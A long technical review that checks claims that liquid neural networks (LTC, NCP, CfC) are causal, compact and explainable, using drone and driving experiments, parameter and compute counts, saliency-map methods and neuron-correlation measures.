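A simple dynamic causal model has the form

dx/dt = (M + I·B)·x + C·I

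In brain research, x is the activity of several regions and I is an input such as a picture shown to a volunteer. M holds the fixed connections between regions, B describes how the input changes those connections, and C describes how the input drives the regions directly. Vorbach and colleagues call the effects in B internal interventions and those in C external ones.

To find the counterparts of B and C in an LTC, they differentiate its equation. For a single neuron with f = tanh(v·x + u·I + b), where v, u and b are trained numbers and A is the neuron's target, the results are

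C = u·A·(1 − f²), taken at x = 0

B = −u·(1 − f²)·[1 + 2·v·f·(A − x)]

Neither is zero in general. Together with the uniqueness of the solution, that completes their proof that LTCs are dynamic causal models.

### Where the argument breaks down

The derivatives are correct, but the uniqueness in the first step means only that the network is deterministic, which does not distinguish LTCs from other networks. A plain neural ODE has a unique solution under the same smoothness condition, as Vorbach and colleagues acknowledge, and an LSTM also has exactly one next state for each state and input.

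The second step holds for the neural ODE as written in the paper, but in practice engineers add inputs. For example, the ODE-RNN used as a comparison in the paper's own experiments takes in a new camera image at every step.

The fourth step is too broad to single out the LTC. The dynamic causal model is a second-order approximation to a general dynamical system with an input, so many systems resemble it. The older kind of continuous-time neuron, dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(v·x + u·I + b), gives C = u·(1 − f²) and B = −2·u·v·f·(1 − f²), which are also generally nonzero. One can take the same derivatives of an LSTM's update. In 2020, Hasani and colleagues had written only that the LTC equation "might resemble" a dynamic causal model.

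The two kinds of model also describe different things. In a brain study, each x represents a particular region, so a connection between two of them is a hypothesis about the brain. In an LTC, each x is the state of an artificial neuron that does not represent anything in particular. Any network that uses its input reacts when that input changes. B and C describe this reaction in an LTC, but they do not show what would happen to the car or the road.

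The fifth step fails for a car controlled by one LTC neuron whose only input is de Haan and colleagues' brake light. The neuron has w = 0.1 and A = 1, and the car brakes whenever the neuron's state is above 0.5. If f is 0.007 when the light is off and 0.993 when it is on, the neuron settles at about 0.07 with the light off and 0.91 with it on. On recordings of a human driver, it brakes whenever the human does, after a short delay. Its equation has a unique solution and non-zero intervention terms, so it meets both conditions of the proof. When it drives by itself, however, it never brakes, because the light never comes on.

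Training would not correct this neuron. Gradient descent reduces the error on the recordings, and that error does not distinguish a controller that responds to pedestrians from another that fits the recordings equally well. Vorbach and colleagues point out that an LTC can be run backwards during training, but this recovers the network's earlier states, not the causes of the driver's behaviour. The "interventions" in their proof are terms in the network's equation, not changes to the scene.

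Other papers accept more of the argument. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a review of scientific computing, agrees that LTCs have the formal properties of a causal model, but warns that they may be harder to use as causal models in practice than structural causal models, which state their assumptions and possible confounders explicitly. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) still credits liquid networks with "strong causal reasoning capabilities", partly because they resemble dynamic causal models.

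### Whether an equation can reveal causes

A network with the right kind of equation can fit the data well without finding the true causes. *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* (2021) shows that, even for simple linear systems, a single observed solution does not determine which differential equation produced it.

Two quantities that both start at 1 and shrink together show the difficulty. Each may shrink at a rate equal to its own size:

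dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y

Or each may shrink at a rate equal to the size of the other:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −x

Both pairs of equations give identical curves, so no amount of data from this one starting point can distinguish them. But if someone holds y at zero from the start, x keeps shrinking under the first pair and stays at 1 under the second. Starting x and y at different values would also distinguish them, which is why varied data help, though a careful expert's recordings tend to lack that variety.

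Neuroscientists have long disputed what dynamic causal models can establish. Karl Friston and colleagues introduced the method in 2003. A researcher proposes several networks of brain regions, fits each to recordings of brain activity and keeps the one that best balances close fit against simplicity. In a 2012 critique, Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues objected that the number of possible networks becomes enormous, that the selection procedure may not be valid and that the chosen model is hard to validate. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues replied to commentaries on the critique in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013).

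A network of only four regions illustrates the first objection. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* puts the number of possible models for such a network at about 10 billion, most of them implausible. The study compared 48, which was a lot at the time. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, examined a shortcut that fits only the largest model and uses it to estimate the scores of all the smaller ones. This saves a great deal of computing time but cannot help if the largest model leaves out an important region.

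When discussing validation, the method's defenders claim less than its name suggests. *Dynamic causal modelling revisited* states that "all models are wrong and there is no true model", and that researchers can infer only that one model is better than another. This is reasonable for a method built on comparing hypotheses, but it gives little support to the argument for LTCs, because training produces a single network and nobody compares rival accounts of what caused the expert's actions.

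Interventions can also overturn a model that fits existing data. In *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, magnetically stimulating part of the brain had an unexpected effect. The researchers then compared their original dynamic causal model with two other families of models and found overwhelming support for one of the new families.

### Drones in a simulated forest

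Vorbach and colleagues supported their theory with experiments on simulated drones, which learned to fly by imitation in a redwood forest and a residential neighbourhood. In the first task, the drone had to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away. In the second, it followed a moving cube along a path of 20 to 30 metres. In the third, which they call hiking, it had to reach a series of cubes, each at least 10 metres from the others.

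They compared an NCP with an LSTM, an ODE-RNN, a CT-GRU and a convolutional network without memory. The four recurrent networks had 32 neurons each and the same design of convolutional head. All the networks trained on flights in clear weather. The researchers then let them fly, 50 times in each condition, and counted the successes:

| Task and conditions | No memory | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | NCP |
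|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cube, clear | 36% | 24% | 18% | 40% | 48% |
| Fixed cube, fog | 6% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
| Fixed cube, light rain | 32% | 22% | 18% | 60% | 52% |
| Fixed cube, heavy rain | 2% | 4% | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| Fixed cube, sometimes hidden | 4% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| Moving cube, clear | 50% | 66% | 52% | 38% | 78% |
| Moving cube, fog | 42% | 62% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
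| Moving cube, light rain | 54% | 56% | 62% | 48% | 84% |
| Moving cube, heavy rain | 28% | 44% | 44% | 42% | 54% |
| Hiking, clear | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 30% |

The NCP came first in eight of the ten conditions, but some of its leads are small. With 50 flights, 48% against 40% is a difference of four flights, which could easily be luck. In the chase through a rainstorm, which MIT News used as an example of the NCP's superiority, it led by five flights. The results for hiking and for the fixed cube in heavy rain are much harder to attribute to chance.

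According to the paper's text, every network did worse in heavy rain, but the NCP's success rate with the fixed cube rose from 48% in clear weather to 60% in heavy rain. Rain is unlikely to help a drone see a cube, so the percentages may vary this much by chance.

On recorded flights from the forest hiking task, the ODE-RNN predicted better than the NCP, scoring −0.896 against −0.676 on a scale where −1 is perfect. Yet the ODE-RNN completed 4% of its hiking flights and the NCP 30%. Good prediction with poor control is the symptom of causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues describe, so causal confusion may well have affected some of the other networks. Accumulating errors could also produce this pattern.

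The experiments are fairly good evidence that this NCP flew the drone better than the other networks did in this simulator, but much weaker evidence of why. The NCP differed from the other networks in both its wiring and its neuron equation, and no experiment varied one while keeping the other fixed. Fog and rain alter the whole image at once, so tests with them cannot show which part of the image the drone was using.

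Vorbach and colleagues relied on saliency maps for that, and reported that only the NCP's maps consistently picked out the cube. But the cube was just one cause of the expert's actions. The expert was a path-planning program, which the preprint describes in more detail. It had the cube's position and used simulated laser measurements to find a way around obstacles, so trees and houses also determined where it flew. The program also kept the camera turned towards the cube throughout the recordings, so the networks were trained on few images of it far off to one side.

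In 2023, when the work moved to real drones, MIT News again wrote that the networks capture "the causal structure of tasks".

### What the claim means for the CfC

The argument is weaker still for the CfC, which has no differential equation to compare with a dynamic causal model and lacks the guaranteed reversibility that Vorbach and colleagues rely on in their account of training. Hasani and colleagues seem to have seen a difficulty, since they speculated in 2022 that causality may be easier to infer from the older networks.

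In the same paper, they also write that CfCs capture the "causal" nature of the older networks, and suggest that the layers shared by f, g and h use the causal learning seen in liquid networks. They offer no proof of either statement, and their driving experiment compares saliency maps and robustness to noise without changing individual features of the scene. The 2022 announcement's description of CfCs as causal therefore rests largely on the fact that they were derived from the LTC.

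### Testing a controller by intervention

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Its examples include general-purpose robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Some researchers attribute such failures to distribution shift caused by feedback and do not consider them a separate problem. Each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

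Most recent work tries to prevent the problem during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to draw the network's attention to the same places. *CIVIL* (2025) considers a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the starting conditions and hides the observations that turn out to be misleading. This method worked on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm.

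No one seems to have published a test of this kind on an LTC, NCP or CfC. The drone simulator would suit one well, because the expert is a program that can compute a command for any scene. A researcher could move only the cube, two metres to the left, and compare the change in the network's command with the change in the expert's. Moving a tree into the drone's path should also change the command, but altering the shadows or the colour of a distant house should not. Running the same test on an LSTM would show whether the liquid network is any better.

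Such a test would measure how closely the controller follows the expert when a real cause changes and how much it reacts when something irrelevant changes. It would cover only the features that the researcher thought to change, so a controller could pass and still depend on something else. Changing one frame would also miss the copycat problem, because that problem involves memory. To detect it, the researcher could push the drone sideways in mid-flight, so that its recent movement suggests one command and the position of the cube suggests another.

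## Compact: what is small and what that buys

Compactness is the easiest of the developers' claims to check, because it only requires counting. But the same network can be tiny or ordinary depending on whether one counts its neurons, the connections between them, its trainable parameters, or the computing steps it needs for each input.

### What stands in front of the 19 neurons

The driving network in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* is known for its 19 neurons and 253 connections. Those neurons receive 32 features rather than the camera image itself, and turn them into a steering command. The image is 200 pixels wide and 78 high, which makes 46,800 numbers at three colour values per pixel. A convolutional head, made up of five convolutional layers and a set of small linear layers, extracts the 32 features from it.

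The head has 79,420 trainable parameters and the controller has 1,065, about 1.3% of the total. The controller has more parameters than connections because each connection has four: its strength, its target value and two that describe its response curve.

IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the institute's announcement of the research, quotes Lechner: "Our systems only use 75,000 trainable parameters." This figure covers the whole system, including the head. It is slightly below the sum of the two counts, 80,485, probably because of how the layers treat the edges of the image. Padding the edges with zeros keeps a convolutional layer's output from shrinking, but the linear layers after it then need more parameters. The layer sizes give 79,420 parameters for the head with padding and 73,852 without. Adding the controller to the unpadded head gives 74,917.

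The purely convolutional network trained for comparison has 5,068,900 parameters, 63 times as many as the NCP system. About 96% of them are in one fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons, which none of the recurrent systems has. Replacing the NCP with an LSTM behind the same head still gives a system 49 times smaller than the convolutional network, so the liquid neurons account for little of the reduction.

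That LSTM has 24,897 parameters and 24,640 connections, about 97 times as many connections as the NCP controller alone. The news site Synced (2020) reported a factor of 970, which is ten times too high. With the shared head included, the NCP system is 23% smaller than the LSTM system.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of a 64-neuron LSTM. An LSTM with 19 neurons needs 3,972 parameters, less than four times the NCP's 1,065. In an open-loop test on drives recorded around Boston, an LSTM of that size had a squared error of 3.38, against 3.17 for the larger LSTM and 3.22 for the NCP. Each model's error varied across the ten test sets by more than these differences. The road tests included only the larger LSTM, so it is not known how the smaller one would have driven.

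### The parameter counts of 2022

For their own lane-keeping test, Hasani and colleagues list the parameters of each system in the preprint of the CfC paper:

| Network | Whole system | Recurrent part |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 2,124,901 | none |
| LSTM | 259,733 | 33,089 |
| CfC-mmRNN | 235,052 | 8,408 |
| NCP | 233,139 | 6,495 |
| CfC | 230,828 | 4,184 |
| Cf-S | 227,728 | 1,084 |

Every recurrent system has 226,644 parameters outside its recurrent part, all in the head they share. The CfC's recurrent part is 87% smaller than the LSTM's, but the complete CfC system is only 11% smaller because the head makes up 98% of it. Replacing the NCP with a CfC reduces the total parameter count by just 1%.

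The NCP's recurrent part has six times as many parameters here as in 2020. The new figure is exactly the count for 19 neurons and 64 inputs with every possible connection: four parameters for each of the 1,577 connections, three for each neuron, two for each input and two for the output. The count therefore probably includes connections that the sparse wiring switches off. Sparse wiring saves memory only if the software doesn't store those connections.

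### Counting the arithmetic

Parameter counts understate the convolutional head's share of the computing. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the image, so each parameter is used in many multiplications. The head of the 2020 system needs roughly 30 to 40 million multiplications per image, depending on the padding, while the 64-neuron LSTM behind it needs about 25,000. Replacing the LSTM with a smaller controller would therefore save less than 0.1% of the system's multiplications.

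The NCP's count of 253 connections also understates how much it computes. Its solver takes six steps per camera frame and computes a separate sigmoid response curve for every connection at each step, or 1,518 per frame. A sigmoid usually takes much longer to compute than a multiplication. The 64-neuron LSTM needs only 320 functions of this kind per frame, though it needs many more multiplications.

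Measurements on real hardware confirm that parameter count is a poor guide to speed. *Braille Letter Reading* (2022) compared several networks on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices. A convolutional network had by far the fewest parameters, but it was slow and used about as much energy as the others. A sequential network that the researchers had expected to be slower was the fastest and used the least energy.

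### What the speed-ups compare

The CfC's speed gain of one to five orders of magnitude is relative to solver-based networks. A CfC is faster because it evaluates its formula once per observation, while a solver evaluates the network at least once per step. Hasani and colleagues estimate that a solver typically takes 10 to 1,000 steps per observation.

An LSTM also computes one update per observation, so the paper gives CfCs and ordinary recurrent networks the same computational complexity. Its theory therefore provides no reason to expect a CfC to be faster than an LSTM.

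The speed-up in the human-activity experiment depends heavily on the baseline. The task is to sort smartphone data into six groups of activities, using 6,554 sequences with 561 measurements at each time step. Hasani and colleagues report a speed-up of "more than 8,752%" for Cf-S over a latent ODE, the most accurate solver-based network. Cf-S took 0.097 minutes per epoch, or pass through the training data, and the latent ODE took 8.49 minutes, so Cf-S was about 88 times as fast.

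The speed advantage is smaller over GRU-D, a gated network whose memory fades during gaps in the data. GRU-D took 0.15 minutes per epoch, 1.5 times as long as Cf-S. Cf-S was also more accurate, by 2.4 percentage points over the latent ODE and 6.4 over GRU-D. The standard CfC trained slightly faster than Cf-S but was only about as accurate as the latent ODE.

The advantage varies a great deal between tasks. These are the training times in minutes per epoch:

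| Task | Solver-based network | Discrete recurrent network | CfC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 8.49 (latent ODE) | 0.15 (GRU-D) | 0.084 |
| Simulated walking robot | 0.78 (LTC) | 0.10 (LSTM) | 0.08 |
| Handwritten digits | 14.57 (ODE-RNN) | 2.48 (LSTM) | 3.62 |

The CfC was about 100 times faster than the solver-based network on the first task, 10 times on the second and 4 times on the third. On hospital records, it was up to 160 times faster than an ODE-RNN. Compared with the discrete networks, the CfC ranged from nearly twice as fast to about a third slower. According to the paper, the performance figures for most comparison networks in the first two tasks come from earlier publications. If those figures include the training times, different hardware could explain some of the smaller gaps.

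All these figures are training times, which matter to a laboratory that has to train many networks. But a car needs each command on time, and training time is only a rough guide to how quickly a trained network can compute one.

### Predictable timing

A camera at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each command. A solver that adjusts its step size takes more steps when the state changes quickly, so it could be late when the scene is difficult. Hasani and colleagues attribute the latent ODE's slow training on the activity data to such extra steps. A CfC performs the same operations for every input, which makes its worst-case running time much easier to establish.

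Having a known number of operations is an advantage over networks with adaptive solvers, but LSTMs and the 2020 NCP have it too. The NCP's designers fixed its solver at six steps per frame because real-time systems have a hard limit on worst-case computing time. Fixing the number of steps makes the solution to the equation somewhat less accurate.

A known number of operations does not guarantee a known running time, because a function such as a sigmoid can take longer for some inputs than for others. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) presents versions of such functions designed to take the same time for every input, and reports their timing to the clock cycle on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common small processor, running at 84 MHz. An engineer could apply the same idea to a CfC or an LSTM.

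### Cheap hardware

At four bytes per parameter, the recurrent part of the 2022 CfC takes up about 17 kilobytes and the whole driving network 923 kilobytes. The recurrent part would fit on a very cheap chip, but the head that processes the camera images would need one with more memory. Small recurrent networks are therefore most useful in devices without a camera, where a few sensor readings can go straight to the recurrent part.

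Discrete networks are already small enough for such devices. *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design* (Qian, Ling and Schiele, 2026) describes an LSTM running on a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. The LSTM processed 32,873 samples a second and performed 11.89 billion operations per joule. *Multiplier-less Neural Network Inference for Low-Power Embedded LSTMs* (2026) describes an LSTM with five neurons and one output neuron. A new form of arithmetic cut its energy use on an FPGA by 25% without lengthening the time needed to compute each output. In a version with 8,000 neurons in 500 layers, the energy used per output fell from 0.44 to 0.36 joules.

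Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, might suit liquid networks better. The clearest evidence that small size helps on such chips comes from spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) compares a spiking network on Intel's Loihi chip with an LSTM on ordinary processors. With inputs arriving one at a time, the spiking network was more than twice as fast and used less than a thousandth of the energy. The paper attributes much of this to the network's size, because the whole network fitted on one of the chip's cores. The comparison changed both the network and the chip, so it does not isolate the benefit of either.

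Spiking networks also run on FPGAs. *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference* (2026) cites a recurrent design by Harmeling and colleagues that takes 1.748 milliseconds and an estimated 1.972 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit. The paper's own design is about 21 times faster and, by its developers' estimate, uses less energy. They caution that such studies differ in their chips, networks, data and methods of measuring power.

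None of these figures is for an LTC or a CfC. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, describes solver-free liquid networks as particularly attractive for embedded devices, but calls for systematic tests of accuracy, latency, energy and memory on such hardware. The most useful test would run a CfC and an equally small LSTM on the same chip, with the same sensor data and numerical precision. That comparison seems to be missing, so the case that liquid networks need fewer computing resources rests mainly on parameter counts.

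### Inspection and proof

Small size helps an inspector more directly. The 2020 controller's memory is 19 numbers, one per neuron, and a person can plot them all against the car's position on the road. A 64-neuron LSTM carries 128 numbers from frame to frame, because each neuron has both a memory and an output. But having fewer curves to look at does not guarantee that any of them means something. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues including Hasani and Rus, uses decision trees to measure how interpretable compact controllers are.

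A small state should also make proofs easier. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can reach, and the computation required generally grows quickly with the number of variables, so 19 are far more manageable than 128. But a proof about the controller alone has to take the 32 features as given. To draw a conclusion about the car, an engineer would also have to show that the head produces suitable features for every image the camera might take, and the head is the same size whichever controller is used.

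## Explainable: what an inspector can learn from the network

One person can look at all nineteen curves, and the developers say that doing so reveals how the network drives. In *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), an article on the AI research website AIhub, Hasani says of the NCP that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that larger deep learning models cannot offer this. The evidence consists mainly of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to matter most, and plots of neuron activity along a road.

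### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Engineers can read some controllers directly. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents one such controller, a small decision tree combined with simple linear formulas. For example, one branch might apply when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away, and a formula would then set the brakes. Engineers can inspect these rules themselves, so they don't have to rely on a separate explanation that could be wrong. The paper reports that the controller matched the comparison methods or beat them by up to 33%.

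When a network is too complicated to read, a researcher has to explain its output afterwards. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. A map that highlights the edge of the road as the basis for steering would look right to a driver, even if the network used the bushes beside the road instead. An inspector who trusts that map may approve an unsafe network.

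An LTC neuron is partly readable. *On the Benefits of Biophysical Synapses* (2023) describes it as a linear system whose coefficients depend on the state. If at some moment the leak w is 0.1, the synapse's opening f is 0.4 and the target A is 1, the equation is dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.4, and the neuron's state x moves toward 0.8. An inspector can calculate exactly how much each synapse contributes to dx/dt at that moment.

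The synapses respond to 32 unnamed numbers from the convolutional head. "The neuron's activity rose because feature 12 rose" may be faithful, but it explains little until someone finds out what in the picture raises feature 12. Farsang and Grosu point out that every parameter in these models has a clear biological meaning. That helps a neuroscientist more than a safety engineer, who can't tell from an artificial synapse's conductance what the car is reacting to.

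### How VisualBackProp makes a saliency map

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe the method behind most of the saliency maps in this research. They developed it at NVIDIA as a tool for debugging networks that steer cars. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, grids that show how strongly each filter responds at each place in the image. VisualBackProp combines them in four steps:

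1. Average the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps, place by place.
4. Repeat until the map is as large as the input image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

A pixel is bright only if every layer responds strongly around its position. The method takes less computation than the network itself, so it can run while the car is driving.

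Bojarski and colleagues also analyse what the map measures. They define a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer by adding up all the paths from the pixel to that layer:

contribution = X · Σ Π [a/(a + b)]·w

The values that VisualBackProp computes are

map value = c · X · Σ Π a

Here X is the pixel's value, a is the activity of each neuron along a path, b is that neuron's bias, w is the weight of each connection and c is a constant. Π multiplies the terms along one path, and Σ adds up the products from all the paths. The second formula is similar but leaves out the weights.

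Suppose two pixels, each with the value 1, feed one neuron through weights of +3 and −1, with no bias, so the neuron's activity is 2. By the first formula, the pixels contribute 3 and −1, but VisualBackProp gives them equal brightness. A bright area may therefore have reduced the response it appears to explain.

A more serious limitation for steering networks is that the map covers only the convolutional layers, which in a liquid network leaves out the whole controller. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones, so it is hard to say that the map truly shows what contributed to the output.

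*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) states that its maps were computed on the convolutional heads. The maps in the CfC paper by Hasani and colleagues also come from the convolutional part, which is not a continuous-time network. Replacing the trained controller with one that always steers left would not change the map for a given image.

The controller influences the map indirectly. The head and controller are trained together, and the error signal reaches the head through the controller, so identical heads can learn different features when paired with different controllers. Comparing the maps is therefore a reasonable way to compare trained heads, but it can't show what the controller did with the features.

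### What the maps show, and how to check them

Hasani said in 2020 that the NCP focused on the kerb and the horizon, and called this behaviour unique among AI systems. The 2024 comparison by Farsang, Lechner and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it is unique to liquid neurons. They trained networks of LTC neurons and of CT-RNN neurons, an older type with a fixed time constant, and wired each type either as an NCP or fully connected. The networks attended mostly to the road in summer and to its edges in winter. With NCP wiring, networks of both types highlighted only the relevant parts of the image, while the fully connected networks also highlighted irrelevant areas.

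"Relevant" here means what the researchers expected a driver to look at, so the comparison tests whether the maps are plausible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging maps this way can mislead, because some saliency methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. They compare such methods to an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

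The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of the checks. In the first, a researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. The map should change markedly as the network loses what it has learned. In the second, the researcher trains a network on shuffled labels, which leaves nothing meaningful to learn. That network's maps should not highlight the features that mattered for the original task.

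*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. Many of the others produced a sensible-looking explanation of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than guessing. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the network but not that the map is faithful.

The 2018 tests did not include VisualBackProp. Applied to a whole steering network, it fails the start of the first check by design, because the layers nearest the output belong to the controller, which the map ignores. It might do better once the randomisation reaches the convolutional layers. But each pixel's own value is a factor in its brightness in the map, as it is in gradient × input. In the textbook's example, gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation. Nobody seems to have published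 this check for an LTC or CfC driving network, although it would need only the trained network and some recorded images.

Researchers still use the randomisation check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but there is a tougher one. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies a test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply, as it did for both masking methods in that paper. A simpler version for a car would cover the part of the image where the map is brightest and check whether the steering changes more than when a random patch of the same size is covered.

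### Plotting neurons along a road

The claim that a person can understand these networks cell by cell predates the driving experiments. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) describes small circuits, modelled on a reflex of the worm *C. elegans*, that balanced a pendulum, drove a simulated car up a hill and parked a robot. In the pendulum circuit, one group of four neurons kept the pendulum from falling to the left, and another four controlled the other side. The two groups competed, much as the corresponding groups do in the worm.

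The driving network of 2020 has no such ready-made labels. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used colour to plot each neuron's activity and time constant along the car's route. They also plotted 13 NCP cells and all 64 LSTM cells against the steering output, to show that the NCP's behaviour was more concise. An inspector might see from such plots that one neuron is active in left-hand bends and another on straight stretches.

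In 2024, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues quantified this visual impression. They measured how strongly each neuron's activity over a drive correlated with the curvature of the road, whether positively or negatively, and averaged the results over all the neurons. A value of 1 means that every neuron's activity correlates perfectly with the curvature, and 0 means that no neuron's activity correlates with it at all.

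LTC neurons in NCP wiring scored 0.662 in summer and 0.636 in winter. CT-RNN neurons in the same wiring scored almost the same, 0.649 and 0.630, with about a quarter of the parameters. A fully connected CT-RNN with 64 neurons scored only 0.395 and 0.321, while fully connected LTC neurons did as well as those in NCP wiring. Apparently either the wiring or the liquid neuron was enough to raise the score, and combining them added little.

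### Farsang and Grosu's comparison of nine networks

Wiring cannot explain the differences in the February 2026 study by Farsang and Grosu, because all nine of its networks were fully connected. The networks trained on both seasons, using images 160 pixels wide and 48 high. Each then drove one kilometre in summer and one in winter in VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from recorded drives. The researchers trained each kind of network three times and measured how strongly its neurons correlated with the road:

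| Network | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 |
| MGU, a simpler gated network | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 |
| LTC | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| LC, one response curve per neuron | 0.477 | 0.428 |
| LC, one curve per connection | 0.462 | 0.533 |
| LRC, one curve per neuron | 0.652 | 0.693 |
| LRC, one curve per connection | 0.645 | 0.766 |

The LC networks vary only the neuron's capacitance, while the LRCs also vary its resistance. Farsang and Grosu did not test a CfC, so their results are not evidence for MIT's 2022 claim that the CfC is explainable.

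The three networks with variable resistance, the LTC and the two LRCs, clearly stand out. The paper presents the LRCs as more than 1.5 times better than the other models, but the LTC beat them both in summer, and the LSTM's summer score is too high for that ratio to hold. The values behind each average vary widely, with a spread of 0.24 to 0.32, probably because some neurons follow the road closely and others hardly at all.

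Farsang and Grosu call the version with one curve per connection considerably better in winter, where it leads the other LRC by 0.07. Earlier results are a reason for caution about gaps of this size. *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks* (Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu, 2024) used the same measure on the same task and reported 0.308 for the MGU in winter, about 0.1 below the 2026 figure. The best LRC's figures are identical in both papers.

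Farsang and Grosu also found that the simpler networks became less interpretable when given more neurons to bring their parameter counts close to that of the largest LRC. They suggest that each neuron in a small network has to learn something more meaningful. Their explanation fits the argument for compact controllers, but it also applies to a small LSTM.

The researchers tested the saliency maps by adding random noise to the images and comparing the maps before and after, on 1,600 pairs of images. They used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. The LRCs' maps changed least, and the LC networks' maps were about as stable as those of ordinary gated networks. Even without noise, the LSTM's maps included irrelevant parts of the scene.

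A stable map suggests that the head extracts similar features despite the noise. But stability is not evidence that the map is faithful, because a map that never changed would score a perfect 1. If noise makes the network react to something different, a faithful map has to change too.

### Whether correlation explains a decision

The 2026 study measures correlation with the network's own steering predictions, which normally follow the road. A network that follows a shadow into a ditch could therefore score as well as one that follows the lane. The useless neuron in the earlier brake-light example would also score very highly on recordings.

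A high correlation does not even show that a neuron affects the output. A neuron with no outgoing connections could track the steering perfectly if it received the same signals as the others. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to a pedestrian in the road would be inactive for almost the whole kilometre and score close to 0, although it would matter most in an emergency.

Neurons can also work together in a way that correlation hides. Let the steering command be s, and let two neurons carry

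h₁ = s/2 + n and h₂ = s/2 − n

where n is some unrelated signal. The network adds the two, n cancels, and the output is exactly s. If n varies twice as much as s, each neuron's correlation with the output is only 0.24, though together they determine it completely.

Smoothness may account for part of the liquid networks' lead. Farsang and Grosu describe the activity of LTC and LRC neurons as smoother than that of the other neurons. A road's curvature also changes slowly, and two slowly changing signals can correlate strongly by chance over one kilometre with few bends. Comparing each neuron's activity with the curvature of a different stretch of road would show how much of the score comes from smoothness alone.

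The 2024 comparison of neurons and wirings allows a rough check of whether the correlation helps predict which networks will fail, because Farsang and colleagues also counted crashes under heavy noise. In summer, the fully connected CT-RNN had the lowest correlation and crashed most, in 68% of runs, but a CT-RNN with 64 neurons in NCP wiring had the second-lowest correlation and crashed least, in 5%. Five networks are too few to settle the question, but these results give no reason to use the correlation as a safety score.

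### Decision trees for single neurons

In 2023, Wang and colleagues took a more demanding approach, asking whether each neuron stands for a recognisable situation, such as "the car is right of centre and pointing left". For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the true state of the simulated world. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions that a person can read. They then trained a classifier to predict the path from the neuron's activity, because a robot in use does not know the true state of the world.

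They call a network disentangled if different neurons stand for different situations. Their most informative measure, the mutual information gap, asks how much better one neuron identifies a situation than any other neuron does. Leaving out a correction for overlapping situations, the gap for one path P is

[I(best neuron; P) − I(second-best neuron; P)] / H(P)

I is the information that a neuron's activity gives about whether the path applies, and H is the uncertainty about this beforehand. The gap is 1 if one neuron identifies the situation perfectly and no other neuron gives any information about it, and 0 if two neurons are equally informative.

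The researchers tested six kinds of network on balancing a pendulum, on making a simulated two-legged animal run and on steering a simulated car from camera images. For the car, the results were:

| Network | Information gap (higher is better) | Paths per neuron (lower is better) | New concepts to learn (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.390 | 4.12 | 1.88 |
| LSTM | 0.195 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
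| GRU | 0.161 | 3.88 | 1.75 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.159 | 5.25 | 2.75 |
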